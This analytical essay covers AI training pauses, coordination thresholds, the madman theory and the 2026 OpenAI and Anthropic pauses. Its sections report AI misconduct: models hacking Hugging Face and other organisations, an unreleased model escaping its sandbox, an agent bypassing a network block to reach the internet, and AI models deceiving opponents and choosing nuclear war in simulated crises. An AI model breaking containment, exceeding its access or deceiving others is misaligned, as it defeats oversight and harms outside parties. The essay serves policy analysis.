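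Suppose both firms expect a stop on a particular date. Waiting for proof lowers a firm's payoff by 4.545 if its rival is willing to stop and raises it by 0.436 if the rival will never stop. The firm should therefore stop on the date if the odds that its rival is willing are at least 0.436/4.545 = 0.096, a probability of 8.7%. Stopping first is riskier. Compared with racing forever, it raises the firm's payoff by 2.067 if the rival is willing and lowers it by 0.436 if not, so the firm needs odds of at least 0.211, a probability of 17.4%.

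If each firm thinks its rival is less than 8.7% likely to be willing to stop, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. Between 8.7% and 17.4%, willing firms may all stop at once or all race forever, depending on what they expect of each other. Above 17.4%, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most (0.211/odds)², where "odds" means the odds each firm gives that its rival is willing. That limit is 24% if each firm puts the probability at 30%, and about 4% if each puts it at 50%.

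In the lowest range, two firms that would both be glad to stop can still race to disaster if each has convinced the other that it is a never-stop type. A firm with that reputation would win a game of chicken, but here the reputation is ruinous, even for the firm that has it.

Trust does not help, however, if the rival really is a never-stop type, because one such firm is enough to cause the disaster. If each firm has a 50% chance of being that type, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them is. The thresholds are low only because these firms are patient and the danger is extreme. If the discount rate is 1 instead of 0.1, the lower threshold rises to 34%, and neither firm would stop first, however much it trusted the other.

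### Faster news can destroy a joint stop before it restores one

The last section's example, in which both firms were known to be willing to stop, favoured fast detection. Doubt about the rival's type complicates this:

| Mean lag | How likely the rival must be to be willing, for a stop on an expected date | The same, for stopping first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1 | 12.2% | 11.1% |
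| 0.5 | 18.5% | 7.9% |

Suppose two firms each think the other is 8.3% likely to be willing to stop. With a mean lag of 4 before one learns that the other has stopped, they can stop together, because waiting for proof would mean a long and dangerous race. Once the lag falls below about 2.3, proof comes quickly enough that each would rather keep racing until it learns that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping becomes possible again only when the lag is below about 0.56, because a firm can then go first and rely on a willing rival to find out soon.

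A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore harm a pause that depends on everybody stopping on the same day. This happens only within a narrow range of mistrust, and nobody could measure a real developer's beliefs precisely enough to tell whether they fall in that range. In practice, monitoring should probably be fast enough to reward whoever stops first. Even with instant monitoring, though, each firm has to think there is at least a 4.7% chance that its rival is willing to stop.

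### Stops that are not permanent

The most important limit of this model is that a firm that stops can never restart, whereas a staged pause is temporary by definition. Being able to restart reduces the loss from stopping first. With the same numbers, a firm that tried stopping against a rival that never stops would lose about 0.21 if it could resume after half a unit of time, compared with 0.44 if it could not.

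A reputation for unpredictability also makes stopping first less likely to persuade a willing rival to follow, because the rival cannot be sure the stop will last. *Racing to Ruin* leaves reversible stops for later work, but notes that threats to resume could support an earlier stop or sustain a race well beyond the point where permanent stops would have ended it.

The model also assumes that the danger disappears when development stops. If the hazard stayed at 1 afterwards, a joint stop would be worth only 1/1.1 = 0.91, less than the 1.18 from racing, and trust would make no difference. And real developers have more than one rival. If four competitors are each 90% likely to be willing to stop, the chance that all four are willing is only 66%.

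### Nixon's secret alert

In 1968 Nixon told his aide H. R. Haldeman that he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he "might do anything to stop the war". He called this the Madman Theory, and many historians think he tried it as president in October 1969. For nearly three weeks, according to the National Security Archive, American nuclear bombers were on higher alert, missile submarines in the Pacific raised their readiness, and warships manoeuvred from the Atlantic to the Sea of Japan. Nixon hoped that a frightened Soviet Union would press North Vietnam to negotiate.

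Nixon kept the operation secret from the American public and from allies, who would have objected. Seitz and Talmadge point out in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability* (2020) that the Pentagon chose forces for their ability to escape notice, not for their relevance to Vietnam. Soviet officials saw that something had changed but had no idea why, and Soviet policy on Vietnam stayed the same. They also didn't find Nixon a convincing madman. One official recalled that Nixon "used to exaggerate his intentions regularly".

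The alert was also dangerous. Commanders had to relax some peacetime safety rules, and a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons came close to an accident. In *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, Sagan and Suri (2003) document that officers resisted or ignored some of the president's orders and carried out others more vigorously than he had asked, so part of what Moscow saw reflected the military's own interests. They concluded that the operation "produced the worst of all worlds" because it was both ineffective and unsafe.

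Nixon's purpose is less certain than this account suggests. State Department historians found no definitive explanation in the records, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011). Nixon may instead have wanted to deter a Soviet nuclear strike on China during the Sino-Soviet border conflict. If so, the alert's failure to end the Vietnam War is little evidence against the madman theory, and the alert may even have worked. But historians who have the president's papers still cannot tell what he was demanding, so Soviet leaders had little chance of working it out at the time.

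### Threats that others saw through

Nikita Khrushchev put much more effort into seeming dangerous. In 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to accept a new status for West Berlin, and he made drunken threats of nuclear war at dinner. Dulles thought him capable of irrational acts, and the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, compared him to Hitler, but the Western powers stayed in Berlin. Nixon, then vice-president, had watched Khrushchev pound the table in Moscow and decided it was for show. Khrushchev also moved missiles to bases near Berlin to strengthen his threat, but American intelligence largely missed them.

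Allies can also make a show of unpredictability less convincing. When President Truman said in 1950 that he had not ruled out using nuclear weapons in Korea, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington and obtained a promise of prior consultation. An AI company's rivals would know that its investors, staff and government might restrain a reckless chief executive in the same way.

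A leader can also seem so unreasonable that opponents see no point in making concessions. Seitz and Talmadge argue that the United States saw Muammar Gaddafi and Saddam Hussein as permanently unreasonable and concluded that concessions would only bring further demands. It bombed Libya in 1986 and overthrew Saddam in 2003. Both cases involved a superpower facing a much weaker state, so most countries could not have responded that way.

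These are selected cases, and a history of crises leaves out rivals who considered a challenge and decided against it. To find cases where deterrence worked, researchers have to compare leaders who were challenged with leaders who were not.

### Leaders with a reputation for madness

In *Crazy Like a Fox* (2020), the political scientist Roseanne McManus used news reports to measure how mad each leader seemed, then checked whether other countries challenged that leader the following year with a threat, display or use of force. The corrected results include 62,384 observations, each covering a pair of leaders for a year or part of one. Challenges occurred in about 0.7% of them. For a leader who would otherwise face that average risk, her estimates imply a risk of about 6% with a strong reputation for madness and 1.1% with a slight one.

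A second test covers 759 disputes that had already begun. The target of the threat or attack responded with military action of its own in 42% of them. In a dispute with that average chance of a military response, the chance rises to about 59% if the leader who started it has a strong reputation for madness. Other states therefore challenge leaders with this reputation more often and are less likely to give way to them.

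The first result is much sturdier than the second. It survives nearly all of McManus's checks, including one that compares only similar cases. The second rests on about 14 disputes started by leaders with a strong reputation for madness, and it disappears when McManus averages reputations over five or ten years. Neither result proves that the reputation caused the trouble. Journalists may call a leader mad because he behaves in ways that provoke other countries. Saddam is one of the two leaders in 12 of the 20 observations that most influence the first result, and he had given his neighbours many other reasons to confront him.

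The one exception in the data is that a slight reputation for madness seems to help a leader in a dispute if his country has less than about 40% of the two sides' combined military strength. The stronger the country, the more the reputation harms its leader. McManus explains this as a commitment problem, since a weaker opponent has no protection if a powerful madman breaks a promise. On this reading, a superpower or a leading AI company should be among the last to try to seem mad.

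McManus's initial research, according to the article on Tufts University's website, suggested that it helps leaders more to have extreme preferences than to use extreme tactics, and more to seem mad about one issue than about everything. A government known to be fanatical about a single border can still make believable promises about other things. In other work, also called *Crazy Like a Fox*, McManus finds that perceived madness makes a leader's threats more credible but promises of peace less credible, especially when the reputation for madness is very strong.

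Survey experiments, which ask people to react to invented leaders, give the theory somewhat more support. Schwartz (2023) ran five of them in *Madman or Mad Genius* and found that perceived madness gives a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries but significantly reduces the leader's support at home, which can cancel those advantages. Respondents do not face the consequences of a bad decision, so they may be more willing than a real government to give in to a madman, or to defy one.

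### The Trump administrations

Donald Trump is the obvious modern test of a reputation for unpredictability. In his first term he demanded that North Korea give up its nuclear weapons and alternated between threats of "fire and fury" and highly conciliatory gestures, but North Korea's nuclear forces grew and improved. In his second term he imposed, paused and reimposed tariffs on most of America's trading partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended this in April 2025 as "strategic uncertainty", which he described as an idea from game theory.

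Other countries soon learned how much pain Trump would accept. He dropped the most extreme tariffs after markets fell that April, and some people on Wall Street began to use the acronym TACO, for "Trump Always Chickens Out". Canadian officials, by contrast, could not tell which concession would satisfy him, because he cited Canada's defence spending, its policing of fentanyl smugglers and its trade practices to justify his measures against it. They had also renegotiated a trade agreement with him during his first term, but he reopened the matter in his second.

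Britain made concessions, but Seitz and Talmadge attribute them to the size of the American economy rather than the president's manner. Their explanation is plausible but hard to prove, because nobody can observe what a more predictable president would have obtained with the same economy.

The 2026 confrontation with Iran followed a similar course to the tariffs. Trump threatened to destroy the Iranian state, then agreed to a ceasefire that left the status of the Strait of Hormuz in doubt, according to *‘Madman Theory’ Confronts a Real Madman*, The Bulwark's review of a book by James D. Boys on the theory's history. The Bulwark is strongly critical of Trump.

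Fortune (2026) offers one explanation for why the tactic has become harder. Nixon seemed dangerous because the American system around him was normally so controlled. Another outburst from someone who is erratic every week does not alarm people, and people soon start to ignore public threats on social media.

### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how AI models handle threats and reputations by having three of them play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action from a list ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They moved simultaneously, and their actions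 did not have to match their announcements.

| Model | Actions that matched announcements | Turns that cited unpredictability as a strategy | Opponents' ratings of "not credible" | Wins in 12 games against other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72–75% | 14% | 8% | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72–75% | 0% | 9% | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 29% | 21% | 4 |

Gemini, the self-declared madman, won the fewest games. It described its reputation for unpredictability as "a tool, not just a trait", swung between restraint and extreme aggression, and was the only model to deliberately choose all-out nuclear war.

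Claude deceived its opponents more selectively. When little was at stake, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. Higher up the escalation ladder, it went further than announced in 70% of medium-level actions and 60% of high-level ones. In one game, it announced a show of nuclear force but instead threatened a strategic nuclear attack. Its opponents failed to adjust even though they had a record of its earlier moves.

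GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight. In one of those eight games, it held back for 18 turns and then launched a series of tactical nuclear strikes when Gemini expected a conventional attack. Random accidents in the simulation could make an action more extreme, and one turned the strikes into all-out war. Only the player whose action had changed knew it was an accident. Accidents occurred in 86% of games, and the models sometimes tried to exploit them, reasoning that an opponent might now think they would do anything.

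Threats seldom worked for any model. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level moves, which included both threats and attacks. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing badly.

Being predictable did not reliably prevent escalation either. When Claude played itself, each side found the other highly credible, yet the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but they played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The outcome depended on the behaviour each side had learned to expect. GPT-5.2's losses in the other open-ended games also show that restraint is a weak strategy when it does not depend on what the opponent does.

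Six games per pair is a small sample, and newer models have replaced all three. Payne's instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so some of the bravado came from those instructions. The games rewarded winning, and a nuclear war had no consequences for the players outside the game. The results are a reason to be careful about using such models as advisers in a crisis, but they are weak evidence about how governments or companies would behave.

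### Uncertain punishment and reliable restraint

A threat works only if defying it is riskier than complying. With the payoffs behind the earlier 6% threshold for yielding, the difference has to be about six percentage points. A leader who is 20% likely to cause a disaster whatever the target does will therefore get nothing, while one who is 10% likely to do so if defied and 1% likely if obeyed will usually get his way. General unpredictability raises both risks, so it frightens people without giving them a reason to comply.

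Uncertainty deters best when it covers only the punishment. Eisenhower's ambiguous warning over Quemoy left China unsure whether attacking the island would bring in the United States, but China had no reason to expect an American attack if it left the island alone. A regulator that makes surprise inspections is unpredictable in the same limited way. During a pause in AI training, a government could leave open whether it would answer a secret training run with sanctions, sabotage or a new race, provided that rivals were confident it would keep to the pause as long as they did.

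A developer that wants its rivals to join a pause gains little from doubt about its own willingness to stop, but that doubt is hard to remove. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would join. Amodei said that he would prefer it too. But a developer that would never stop could easily say the same, since it would gain if its rivals believed it and stopped.

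Suppose a firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Under the thresholds above, it would stop first if that chance rose to 17.4%, which would take evidence about 2.4 times as likely to come from a willing rival as from a never-stop type. A friendly answer at a conference probably isn't strong enough. An actual halt in training is better evidence, because faking one would require a never-stop type to give up some of the progress it wants.

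## Company pauses in 2026 and how rivals responded

A pause in training is good evidence of a company's willingness to stop only if the company gives up something by pausing. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in August 2026 and again in September, and Anthropic postponed a training run in November. How much each company gave up depends on what it stopped, for how long, and what work it continued.

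### Designing a pause

Anyone planning a pause has to decide what will trigger it, what work will stop, how long it will last, what must happen before work resumes, and who will check.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, made the idea of a pause famous with an open letter. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. The letter included no test for when training could safely resume. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but the leading developers did not pause.

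Later that year, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, set out a fuller scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause the relevant work and notify the others, who would pause similar work. They would then study the capability, add safeguards, and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett considered four ways of getting developers to comply: public pressure, an agreement among the developers, a shared auditor, and law. One weakness is that a company could avoid some pauses by testing less thoroughly, and public pressure alone would not easily prevent this.

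In June 2026 Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same. A single refusal would therefore let all of them continue, unlike GovAI's scheme, in which all companies stop if any of them fails a test. Tech Trenches called the offer "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". That criticism is too harsh if the race is a stag hunt, in which a company willing to pause gains from knowing that others would join it. But Anthropic gave up nothing by making the offer, so a company with no intention of stopping could have made it too.

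### OpenAI stops twice

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to KTVU. OpenAI slowed its training the following month. An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI also had early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety rules.

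OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results and follows pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. After the two weeks, the largest planned run and a significant share of other work remained on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. It moved safety research first. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued so the company could study how its models behaved before scaling up.

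The company also set a rule for much smaller pauses. If its monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should halt the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* describes a real test of this arrangement on 20 September. During a training exercise, an agent had to find obscure information without internet access. When its ordinary searches failed, it tried to contact a public chatbot, but the network blocked the request. It then found a way around the block, checked the connection with a simple question about France, and sent 18 requests for help with its task. The automatic shutdown did not work, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after receiving the alert, five times the limit OpenAI had announced a month earlier.

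OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Its safety case (its argument that the work was safe) had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The company said it would resume after confirming that it had closed the gap and after further red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. This condition was well designed in one respect, because it followed directly from the assumption that had failed. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counted this as the company's second pause in three months and linked it to agents probing government websites.

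On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. This is a reason to pause a release as well as training.

OpenAI set no end date for the September pause. In its 30 November statement, it referred to the pause in the past tense and said it had come "at a real competitive cost", but did not say how long the pause lasted or how large that cost was. A rival judging OpenAI's willingness to stop would want to know both, since a six-week pause would be much stronger evidence than a three-day one.

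### Anthropic's three halts

Anthropic announced a training delay and a 14-day wait before new models help with research. It also announced a hold on the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. No incident triggered the training delay. Amodei said Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard of safety.

During the delay, Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety, security and related work, in addition to the dozens who moved earlier, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It is training sensitive models on isolated computers to make their weights harder to steal, and replacing outside suppliers' software with its own. It says it has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to recover some, but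 by no means all, of the lost time.

Anthropic also continued to release products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading. Earlier that year, with much less publicity, Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June. That looks like a larger sacrifice, and Amodei later wrote that it had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

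The main choices in the three training pauses were:

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Hugging Face break-in and signs that Astra might be a critical cyber risk | An agent reached the internet during an offline exercise | No incident |
| **What stopped** | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, including the largest planned run | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Pretraining of the next model |
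| **Length** | Two weeks, but no date for the largest run | No end date | At least six weeks |
| **Condition for resuming** | Tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment | Gap closed and more red-teaming done | Company satisfied with its progress |
| **What continued** | Smaller runs and evaluations | Work with less capable models | Smaller-scale research and existing products |

In each case the company itself decided whether it had met the condition. OpenAI's September pause was the broadest and had the most specific condition, while Anthropic's was the only one that began without an accident. An accident gives a company a clear reason to stop and a clear problem to fix, but waiting for one is a poor plan for dangers that might leave no chance to try again.

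### What rivals did

The clearest contrast is with Google, which released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick spoke of "early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build better AI. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration.

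The four releases are weak evidence that Google took advantage of its rivals' caution. A model released in October had probably been in training for months, so Google may have made the important decisions before OpenAI's September pause. All four releases also came before Anthropic announced its delay. The start date of Google's next large training run would be a better sign of how it responds, but outsiders cannot see it.

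Alberto noted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all expressed support for Amodei's September essay. Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. A few hours after Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI proposed common limits on how capable AI systems should become, but did not announce a matching delay. It complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards.

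Amodei thinks companies can follow a rival's example without any agreement, which he calls a "race to the top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This may work for practices that are easy to copy, such as publishing risk reports. It is less likely to work for a pause, because a company that copies one loses ground in the race, and a company that doesn't may gain customers while the others wait.

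Another reason OpenAI's two pauses are weak evidence of imitation is that each followed a failure in the company's own systems, so it might have paused regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed similar incidents between late July and mid-September, in which their models had hacked other organisations during testing. If several companies become more cautious after similar accidents, their behaviour can look coordinated even when none of them is responding to the others.

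### What investors did

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement and closed at $106.45, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. However, Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus of 26 October that it had delayed pretraining of a new model by more than a month to protect the weights from theft.

Buying by index funds may also explain the rise. MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which obliged funds that track them to buy the shares. The shares were up about 7% in the morning, about 11% by early afternoon and 15.9% at the close. That pattern fits index funds buying late in the day, but it also fits investors gradually deciding they liked the news.

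The shares were also already recovering. Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reported that they had been listed at $83 and had fallen to $73.85 on 25 November. The closing figures for 30 November imply a price of $91.88 before the announcement, 24% above that low. The delay did not visibly hurt the share price, but one day's trading is too little evidence that investors reward caution.

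### How much time six weeks buys

WSOC-TV reported that Amodei described the delay as substantial because the leading American companies are usually a few months apart at most, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. The six-week delay is nearly half of a three-month lead and 12% to 23% of a six-to-12-month lead. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of work in late 2026 produced about as much improvement on those tasks as 12 weeks in late 2025.

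These figures measure the delay to one training run, but a safety advocate would care more about when dangerous capabilities arrive. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated this in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). In the group's simulation of how AI progress feeds back into AI research, delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while research and development continued delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

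On this estimate, Anthropic recovers about 94% of the lost time. That could happen if the next model would make Anthropic's research 6% faster. Researchers working without it for 42 days would then lose 6% of that time, or about two and a half days of progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) explains a related result similarly: research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

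They and others used versions of the same simulation to compare different measures:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 37 days until superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days until superintelligence |
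| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year until an "intelligence explosion" |

The rows use different milestones, so they are only roughly comparable. The 14-day wait adds more delay than the six-week delay because it repeats with each new model. This holds only if Anthropic keeps to the wait throughout the time AI is speeding up research, and so far the company has adopted it as an experiment. The largest delay comes from the cap proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). In the paper's example, a company that uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable shifts most of that to customers and safety work.

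All these estimates depend on one group's view that AI will soon greatly speed up AI research. Someone who doubts this would expect the waiting periods to matter less, since there would be less acceleration to hold back.

A delay can also reduce risk without postponing capabilities. If Anthropic trains its next model on isolated computers, the weights will be harder to steal from the start. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the company would raise the safety threshold while hardly slowing itself down. The two-to-three-day estimate excludes this benefit, but nobody outside Anthropic can yet say how large it is.

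### Ground lost to less careful companies

A long-standing objection to a one-sided pause is that it lets whoever cares least about safety take the lead. OpenAI is somewhat sympathetic to this objection, and argued in its November statement that shared standards would protect companies more cautious than their rivals.

The estimate of two to three days weakens this objection in Anthropic's case. If the delay hardly postpones new capabilities, the company cannot have lost much of its lead. It may still have lost revenue: Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But a critic cannot consistently complain both that the pause lets rivals win the race and that it is too small to matter. A longer and broader pause would improve safety more, but would also be more open to the objection.

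When American companies slow down, Chinese developers may slow down too, which would limit how much of their lead the American companies lose. Chinese developers copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, and train on the outputs of American models. According to ChinaTalk, they are six to seven months behind the United States, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely.

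A leading developer can also give up some computing power without necessarily losing its lead, because each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. Suppose a developer's computing power doubles every six months. If it permanently gives up half, it will stay six months behind where it would have been, but the gap will not grow. A developer with a seven-month lead would still be about a month ahead if its rival kept growing at the same rate.

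ChinaTalk's argument is about a slowdown by the whole American industry. If only Anthropic pauses, Chinese companies can follow OpenAI and Google instead, and Anthropic loses ground to all of them. The AI Futures Project is also more pessimistic about how much the American lead can help. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small, and no American lead is nearly that long.

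### Catching up after a pause

During a pause, a company can build up data and ideas to use afterward. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a strict pause in which companies may use their computing power only to serve customers. Their staff could still find more efficient ways to run existing models. The companies could also produce training data in advance, or buy it from an outside firm that used their models to produce it.

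Suppose a company that normally makes one unit of progress a week stops for 12 weeks. In the four weeks after it resumes, it makes its usual four units and recovers nine of the 12 it missed. It is then only three weeks behind schedule, but it has moved at more than three times its usual speed since resuming. If the danger comes from capabilities advancing faster than safety work, this burst might be worse than slower, steady progress. How much worse depends on how well the safety staff used the 12 weeks.

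A six-week pause that lets research continue is unlikely to produce a burst on that scale. For longer pauses, the AI Futures Project suggests forbidding companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data, with auditors and protected whistleblowers to enforce the rule. After an initial pause, companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research. They would have to publish nearly all their safety results, so that nobody could gain an advantage by disguising ordinary research as safety work. About 5% would be left for making models more capable, which would slow progress steadily and leave less to catch up on.

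Fudenberg and Koh found that a pause is easiest to get early, while the danger is small. The AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time to come late, when models are more dangerous and also more useful for safety research. The group counts it as a drawback that a fixed cap on computing power gains most of its time in the early stages. The two views are compatible, since the easiest time to pause need not be the most valuable. However, a company that uses up its lead on an early pause may not have it later.

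### Publicity and the protection of incumbents

Some critics regard Anthropic's delay as advertising. David Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, thinks Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests cannot be aligned. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he observes that Amodei was very concerned about AI, but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Tech Trenches points out that the company described the same delay to investors as a risk in October and to the public as leadership in November.

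However, the prospectus is also some evidence that the delay was real. A false statement in it could have had legal consequences, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. Anthropic also first disclosed the delay there, where it looked like bad news. And if a company pauses work for publicity, the pause still slows that work.

Publicity makes a pause less informative to rivals, because a company that would never stop might still announce a short delay for good press. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose a rival thinks there is an 8% chance that Anthropic is willing to stop. If a willing company would announce a six-week delay 60% of the time and an unwilling one would do so 40% of the time, the announcement raises the rival's estimate only to about 12%. If a willing company would accept a four-month delay 50% of the time and an unwilling one only 10% of the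 time, that delay would raise the estimate from 8% to 30%. This is why the quiet delay of Mythos may have been the better signal, provided that rivals knew about it.

The other accusation is that established companies want slower progress to protect themselves from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that regulating laboratories that can afford many lawyers lets them write the rules and keep others out. He also thinks Amodei says too little about who would restrain the regulator.

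This objection applies more to legislation than to Anthropic's own delay, which binds nobody else. Whether a mandatory pause would protect incumbents depends on its design. Ordering every company to stop would preserve the current ranking, while a limit on capability would restrain the leaders first and let others catch up, which is against the leaders' interest. The AI Futures Project notes that a cap on computing power applies to every frontier company equally, so a government could not easily use it against one it dislikes. Officials would have much more room to do that if they judged each company's safety case separately.

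### Open-ended conditions and published tests

Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. With such an open-ended condition, a company that discovers mid-pause that the problem is worse than it thought will not be tempted to resume merely because it has passed an outdated test. But outsiders cannot tell whether a company has resumed because it solved its problems or because it grew impatient.

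The same difficulty affects Amodei's larger promise to stop altogether if Anthropic comes to believe it cannot build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not explain how the company would find this out.

OpenAI wants developers to agree on capability thresholds, which no company would cross until it had shown its safeguards were good enough. It proposes measuring capability with perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how unsure a model is about text it has not seen. It equals exp(−average of ln p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that came next. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a threshold would be a level that developers agreed not to go below.

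*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems with the measure, all of which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged. It is hard to compare between companies, it is remote from tests that developers can act on, it misses improvements made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. The third problem is particularly awkward for OpenAI, because both the training it paused in August and the large run it kept on hold were reinforcement learning, which a limit on pretraining perplexity would not have restrained.

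Larsen and colleagues add that developers could cheat. They give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. If one token in 200 contains a Z, and the developer trains a model with a perplexity of 8 to give those tokens a probability of one in a billion, its measured perplexity rises to about 8.8, although it loses almost no useful ability. A real cheat would have to be less obvious, but developers would have many other options. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, and harder to game than safety cases that companies write themselves.

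A limit on pretraining perplexity might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which it would not restrict. That would be counterproductive, because the agent that reached the internet in September did so during a training exercise after failing at its task, and OpenAI had spent August trying to make such training safer.

A perplexity limit would show only when to stop. OpenAI proposes to decide when developers may continue by looking first at monitorability (how well people can follow what a model is doing), because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. It has not proposed a figure for monitorability, and it accepts that applying the standards will take some judgement. A developer that stopped at a precise limit could therefore restart under a vague standard, much as Anthropic may do in January.

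The AI Futures Project has suggested limiting the danger directly instead, by having outside assessors estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe and capping it at perhaps 1% a month. Even at that limit, three companies would have a combined 40% chance of causing one within about 17 months. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Assessors would also struggle to estimate such risks, and by December the group preferred caps on computing power, which auditors can measure.

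Published numbers are useful even when imperfect. Because OpenAI had announced its 30-minute limit, anybody could see in September that its staff had taken five times as long. Nobody can check Anthropic's January decision in the same way unless the company says beforehand what would satisfy it. It could do so without settling the argument over perplexity, for example by listing the security work it must finish before training starts and asking its embedded evaluators to report whether that work is done.

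## Postponed rules, uncertain enforcement and surprise inspections

A law could set out what a developer must do before it trains or releases its next model, instead of leaving this to the developer's judgement. But governments postpone laws, suspend them and announce others that they never enact, so a developer has to decide how much to spend on safeguards that the law may not require.

### The value of waiting

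In 1983 the economist Ben Bernanke explained why firms hold back from investments they cannot undo when they expect to know more soon. A firm that waits can still invest if the news is good and keep its money if the news is bad. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) developed the idea by treating the chance to invest later as an option with its own value. Investing today uses up that option, so the expected return has to cover the option's value as well as the cost of the investment.

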